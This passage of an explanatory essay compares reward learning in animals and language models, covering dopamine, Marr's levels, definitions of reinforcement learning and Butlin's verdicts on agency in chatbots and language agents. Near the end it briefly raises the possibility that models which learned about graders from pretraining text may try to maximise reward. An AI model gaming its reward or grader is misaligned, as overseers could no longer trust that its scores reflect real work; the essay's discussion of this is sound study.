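The point about extra machinery also still holds. Suppose a model chooses from 50,000 tokens at each step, and only one string of 20 tokens solves a problem. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings, so a network that picked tokens at random would in practice never earn a reward. A pretrained model that solves the problem once in 100 attempts will earn its first reward after about 100 attempts on average. Reward can then make the solution common, but pretraining has already narrowed the search most of the way. The student in the library has a similar advantage from having read about L'Hôpital's rule in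 a textbook.

### What dopamine experiments show about control

The commenter's other evidence was that stimulating reward circuits, or taking drugs that affect dopamine, changes what people and animals do. This shows that dopamine matters for behaviour, but not that dopamine alone controls it. Cutting the power to a lift stops it, even though the power supply doesn't determine which floor the lift goes to.

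Dopamine drugs can change how people plan, or how quickly they decide, without changing what they have learned. Dopamine also seems to matter more for wanting a reward than for liking it. In some learning tasks, working memory and habit explain people's choices better than stored values do.

Reinforcement signals do not explain control by themselves, because two people with the same history of rewards can behave differently. For example, two commuters may have taken the same road every day with the same results. If one of them hears on the radio that the road is closed, only that one will take another route. A reinforcement learner can use such information if it has a model of the road network, but then the model accounts for much of its behaviour.

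### Marr's three levels

Part of the dispute comes from mixing up levels of explanation. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists them as computational, algorithmic and hardware. The first concerns the problem a system solves, the second the steps that solve it, and the third the physical parts that carry out those steps.

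For example, two people might each sort a pack of cards. One repeatedly picks out the lowest remaining card, while the other sorts small piles and then merges them. They solve the same problem with different algorithms. A machine that repeatedly picked out the lowest remaining card would use the same algorithm as the first person, but a different physical mechanism.

| Level | Animals | Reward-trained language models |
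|---|---|---|
| Problem | Find actions that bring good outcomes over a lifetime | Find outputs that score well, usually in separate attempts |
| Algorithm | TD-like errors in part of the dopamine system, alongside planning, working memory and habit | TD errors in PPO, comparison within a group in GRPO |
| Physical mechanism | Dopamine and other signals change synapses | Computer chips calculate a gradient and change stored numbers |

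Humans and reward-trained language models are most alike at the level of the problem and least alike at the level of physical mechanism. The claim that consequences shape behaviour in both requires only a shared problem. The claim that both have the same learning signal is about the algorithm, so neither a shared problem nor different hardware can settle it. The two claims about goals and reward-seeking are about the policy that learning produces, which can itself be described at each of these levels. For example, a rat that plans a route and a rat that looks up a stored value both solve the problem of where to turn, but they use different algorithms.

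The forum essay criticizes an algorithm that strengthens a direct link from situation to action with each reward. One of its critics replied by citing the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which defines reinforcement learning by the problem to be solved and counts any method that solves it as reinforcement learning. By this definition, the student in the library could be a reinforcement learner and still reason about the equation.

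The essay's author answered that once a system does so much other work, there is no reason for a single reward number to determine the final decision. This is a fair challenge to theories of the brain, and some evidence suggests there are several signals rather than one. For example, a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Language models are often trained using a single score, but that score isn't used to choose the tokens they produce.

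### Narrow and broad definitions

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, says that whether the brain uses reinforcement learning depends on how broadly the term is defined. In his view, the brain doesn't use any of the algorithms that machine-learning researchers currently publish under that name, but it does use reinforcement learning if the term covers anything that obeys the psychologist Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, under which actions with good outcomes become more frequent.

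Byrnes prefers to apply the term "reinforcement learning" to brains, because AI researchers would surely use it for a brain-like algorithm if somebody published the code. A neuroscientist friend of Byrnes objects that the term wrongly suggests that reward is in the environment and that the brain maximises a sum of future rewards with a fixed discount for delay.

The broad definition covers some very simple learners, including headless cockroaches and locusts. In one experiment, researchers wired together two legs from different animals. Whenever the first leg straightened far enough to touch salt water, both legs received a shock. The first leg could escape shocks by bending, while the second received them whatever its position. When the researchers later tested the legs separately, the first avoided the shock significantly more often than the second.

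Even a headless insect can meet the broad definition, so we can infer little about how people learn from the fact that they meet it too. The definition does exclude a process that strengthens every response equally, whether right or wrong, and it excludes pretraining, which involves no reward. It also lets us predict that behaviour will change when its consequences do, but not what a rat will do after devaluation or which mistakes a person will repeat.

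A definition somewhere between the two has also come up in forum discussions. It has three conditions:

- Some of the learner's outputs are better than others.
- Nothing tells the learner, even afterwards, what the ideal output would have been.
- The learner therefore has to balance trying new outputs against repeating those that have worked.

A base model fails the second condition because its training text supplies the correct next token. A model trained with RLVR meets all three conditions. So does a child learning to ride a bicycle, who finds out that a movement led to a fall but not which movement would have prevented it. This definition is more useful than the law of effect because it separates reward learning from imitation. But it describes a problem more than an algorithm, so the child and the model could both meet it even if they don't both learn from prediction errors.

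### Butlin on reinforcement learning and agency

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether reinforcement learning makes a system an *agent*, something that acts in pursuit of goals. A thermostat responds to temperature and a heart performs a function, but most people would call neither an agent. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an agent must have learned to respond selectively to its surroundings. An image classifier meets this condition, since it has learned to label pandas as pandas, and Butlin takes this as a reason to require more of an agent.

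The missing condition is sensitivity to *instrumental value*, the contribution an output makes to later success. A program playing an Atari game may need to make a move that earns no points now but leads to a screen where it can earn many. Reinforcement learning makes such moves more frequent because of the points that follow. An image classifier can't learn in this way because its label for one image doesn't affect which image comes next.

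For Butlin, an agent's outputs must come from a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. This leads to verdicts on several less obvious cases:

| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that learns which slot machine pays best | Generally not | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| Planner that received a complete model from its programmer | No | It has not learned |
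| Reward-trained system whose weights no longer change | Yes | The earlier learning still explains its outputs |
| System that learned by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner | No | Its own learning was not sensitive to instrumental value |
| Base language model | No | In pretraining, its outputs did not affect its later inputs |

TD errors are one way to make learning sensitive to instrumental value, but Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control. This method waits until an episode ends, records how much reward followed each action, and favours the actions with the highest average reward. GRPO also learns from final scores without TD errors, so a model trained with it could be an agent in Butlin's sense without sharing a learning signal with dopamine neurons.

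The verdict on copies is the hardest to accept. Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger, reward-trained one. If the copy were perfect, no behavioural test could distinguish them, yet only the original would be an agent. Butlin accepts this, and says that even an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. The distinction is of little use to a developer who wants to know how a system will behave when an outcome loses its value, because the original and a perfect copy would respond identically.

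Butlin also warns that having a goal in this sense is different from acting in a goal-directed rather than habitual way. The model-free rat that runs towards a box with little food in it is an agent on this account. Proving that a language model is an agent would therefore not show that its behaviour is goal-directed in the psychologist's sense.

Butlin (2023) comes closer to the psychologist's distinction in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. Butlin argues that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of the environment to search ahead can also act for reasons. The model-based rat can turn right because that leads to the better box. Reward training doesn't build such a search into a language model, so researchers would have to test whether a particular model has learned one.

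### Butlin's verdict on language agents

A *language agent* is a language model inside a larger program, which typically stores memories, keeps a list of goals and turns the model's text into actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some language agents have beliefs and desires. According to the PhilPeople abstract of *The agency in language agents*, Butlin replies that it isn't obvious that language agents are agents, because they select outputs by querying a language model.

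The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise the verdicts Butlin reaches on four kinds of system:

- A chatbot without fine-tuning is a borderline case. It depends on whether the model's learning within a prompt is systematic enough.
- A chatbot trained with RLHF is an agent, with the qualification that its training rewards responses to single prompts, not whole conversations.
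- The 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town where each character consults a language model about what to do next, are agents. They have goals, store memories and draw general lessons from them.
- Reflexion, a program that evaluates its own attempts in order to do better next time, is clearly an agent.

This is a looser standard for agency than that of the 2022 paper, which denied that base models were agents. It differs by treating learning within a prompt as a possible source of agency, even though such learning does not change the weights.

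Butlin doubts, however, that existing language agents have desires. The slides illustrate this doubt with Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who turns on radios whenever he can but sees nothing good in doing so. Radioman has something that functions like a goal, but most people would hesitate to call it a desire. Butlin proposes that a desire must also take part in practical reasoning, and that the agent must have acquired it through processes that tend to make desires fit together. In people, for example, frustration can lead someone to give up one of two conflicting desires. In Smallville, by contrast, the designers gave the characters their goals.

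It is unclear whether a desire requires these features or whether human desires just happen to have them. Whether a network trained to predict text meets the condition about practical reasoning is partly an empirical question, because it may or may not have learned to choose actions that serve a stated goal.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues claim that whether a system is an agent depends on how an observer describes it. They start from four common requirements: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to pursue them. They argue that each requirement depends on a prior choice, and they call the set of choices a *reference frame*.

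The requirement of having goals is hard to apply because behaviour alone does not reveal what a system is trying to maximise. An observer could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of keeping the setting at 20. Any behaviour is also consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome, since all actions would then be equally good. An observer needs a further principle to rule out such descriptions, such as a preference for goals that help to predict what the system will do.

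Whether a chatbot meets Butlin's criterion also depends on what counts as one action, and the same training run can be described in two ways. If each token is an action, every output changes the chatbot's next input, and RLHF can teach it to write a token for the sake of later ones. If the whole response is one action, and the score ends the episode, RLHF looks more like the slot-machine problem, which generally doesn't produce agents. The choice matters less for a model that runs code and reads the results over many turns, because each action affects later inputs under either description.

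Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they also mention choosing between frames by usefulness, and a useful frame isn't arbitrary in the ordinary sense. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Once researchers agree on what counts as the system and its actions, they can still find out whether it changes its behaviour after devaluation, whatever they call it.

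Another response is to drop the yes-or-no question. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an agent by a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, also proposes a profile, with acting for reasons as one of several dimensions. A profile lets researchers say that a language model resembles a person in planning and differs in autonomy, without deciding whether the model is an agent.

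### Where the reward comes from

An animal's brain produces its own reward signals, while developers decide how to score a language model's outputs. *Transforming Agency* (2024) treats this kind of difference as fundamental, arguing that a language model is not an autonomous agent because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals.

The best reply is that whether a reward is internal depends on where one draws the boundary around the learner. Byrnes's theory, which Asterisk describes, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem, which evolution has largely fixed, produces the rewards that train the rest. Reward therefore reaches the cortex from outside, much as a developer's score reaches a language model.

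Byrnes's theory includes a rough counterpart to the reward model in RLHF. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist may feel ashamed, even though the steering subsystem has no innate concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits elsewhere in the brain learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions, which connects learned concepts to innate signals. A reward model similarly learns to predict people's judgements and extends them to answers that nobody has judged. Neuroscientists have not confirmed the details of Byrnes's theory.

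The remaining difference is how much the reward depends on the learner's own state. Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal, and people can learn from an otherwise meaningless image that signals they have met their current goal. A young songbird compares its notes with its memory of an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to that memory or moves away from it. In RLVR, a unit test gives the same score to the same code whatever the state of the model that wrote it. Developers could build a grader that takes the model's state into account, so this difference between brains and current training methods isn't a necessary one.

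### Learning after training

People learn throughout their lives, whereas developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it. According to Asterisk, no current AI system is capable of fully continuous learning.

This difference matters a lot for the claim about a shared learning signal, because that claim can apply only while a system's weights are changing. It matters less for agency and goals. On Butlin's account, a system remains an agent after its weights stop changing, because its past learning still explains what it does. A devaluation test requires preventing new learning from reward, so fixed weights don't interfere with it.

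Animals sometimes suspend learning too. When a songbird sings to a potential mate instead of practising alone, its brain suppresses the error signals that would otherwise change its song. The bird's brain switches learning off and on as the situation changes, while a chatbot's weights stay fixed until a developer trains it again.

### Learning before reward

Babies receive rewards from birth, while a language model usually reads an enormous amount of human text before its first reward. Chai and Railton say that learning language this way is fundamentally different from how humans learn it. A baby's actions affect what it experiences next, since crying may bring a parent into the room, but a model's predictions during pretraining don't affect which passage it sees next.

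One reply is that people also learn a great deal without reward. They learn which events follow which, copy other people and read instructions. An adult in a laboratory task has decades of knowledge and has just heard the rules, so the adult's situation is more like RLVR on a pretrained model than like a newborn's. The resemblance is weaker for a mouse, which gets no instructions.

The order of learning still affects what reward can reinforce. A language model may have learned about graders from text before it receives its first score, which is one reason Turner now takes more seriously the possibility that such models will try to maximise reward.

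Pretraining also complicates the evidence from behaviour. People with goals wrote most of the pretraining text, so a model can learn from it how people pursue goals, explain their choices and respond when they no longer want something. A reward-trained model that passes a devaluation test might have learned to do so entirely by imitation. Researchers can check this by giving the base model the same test, with a few worked examples to show the format. If the base model passes, reward training cannot be the source of the ability.
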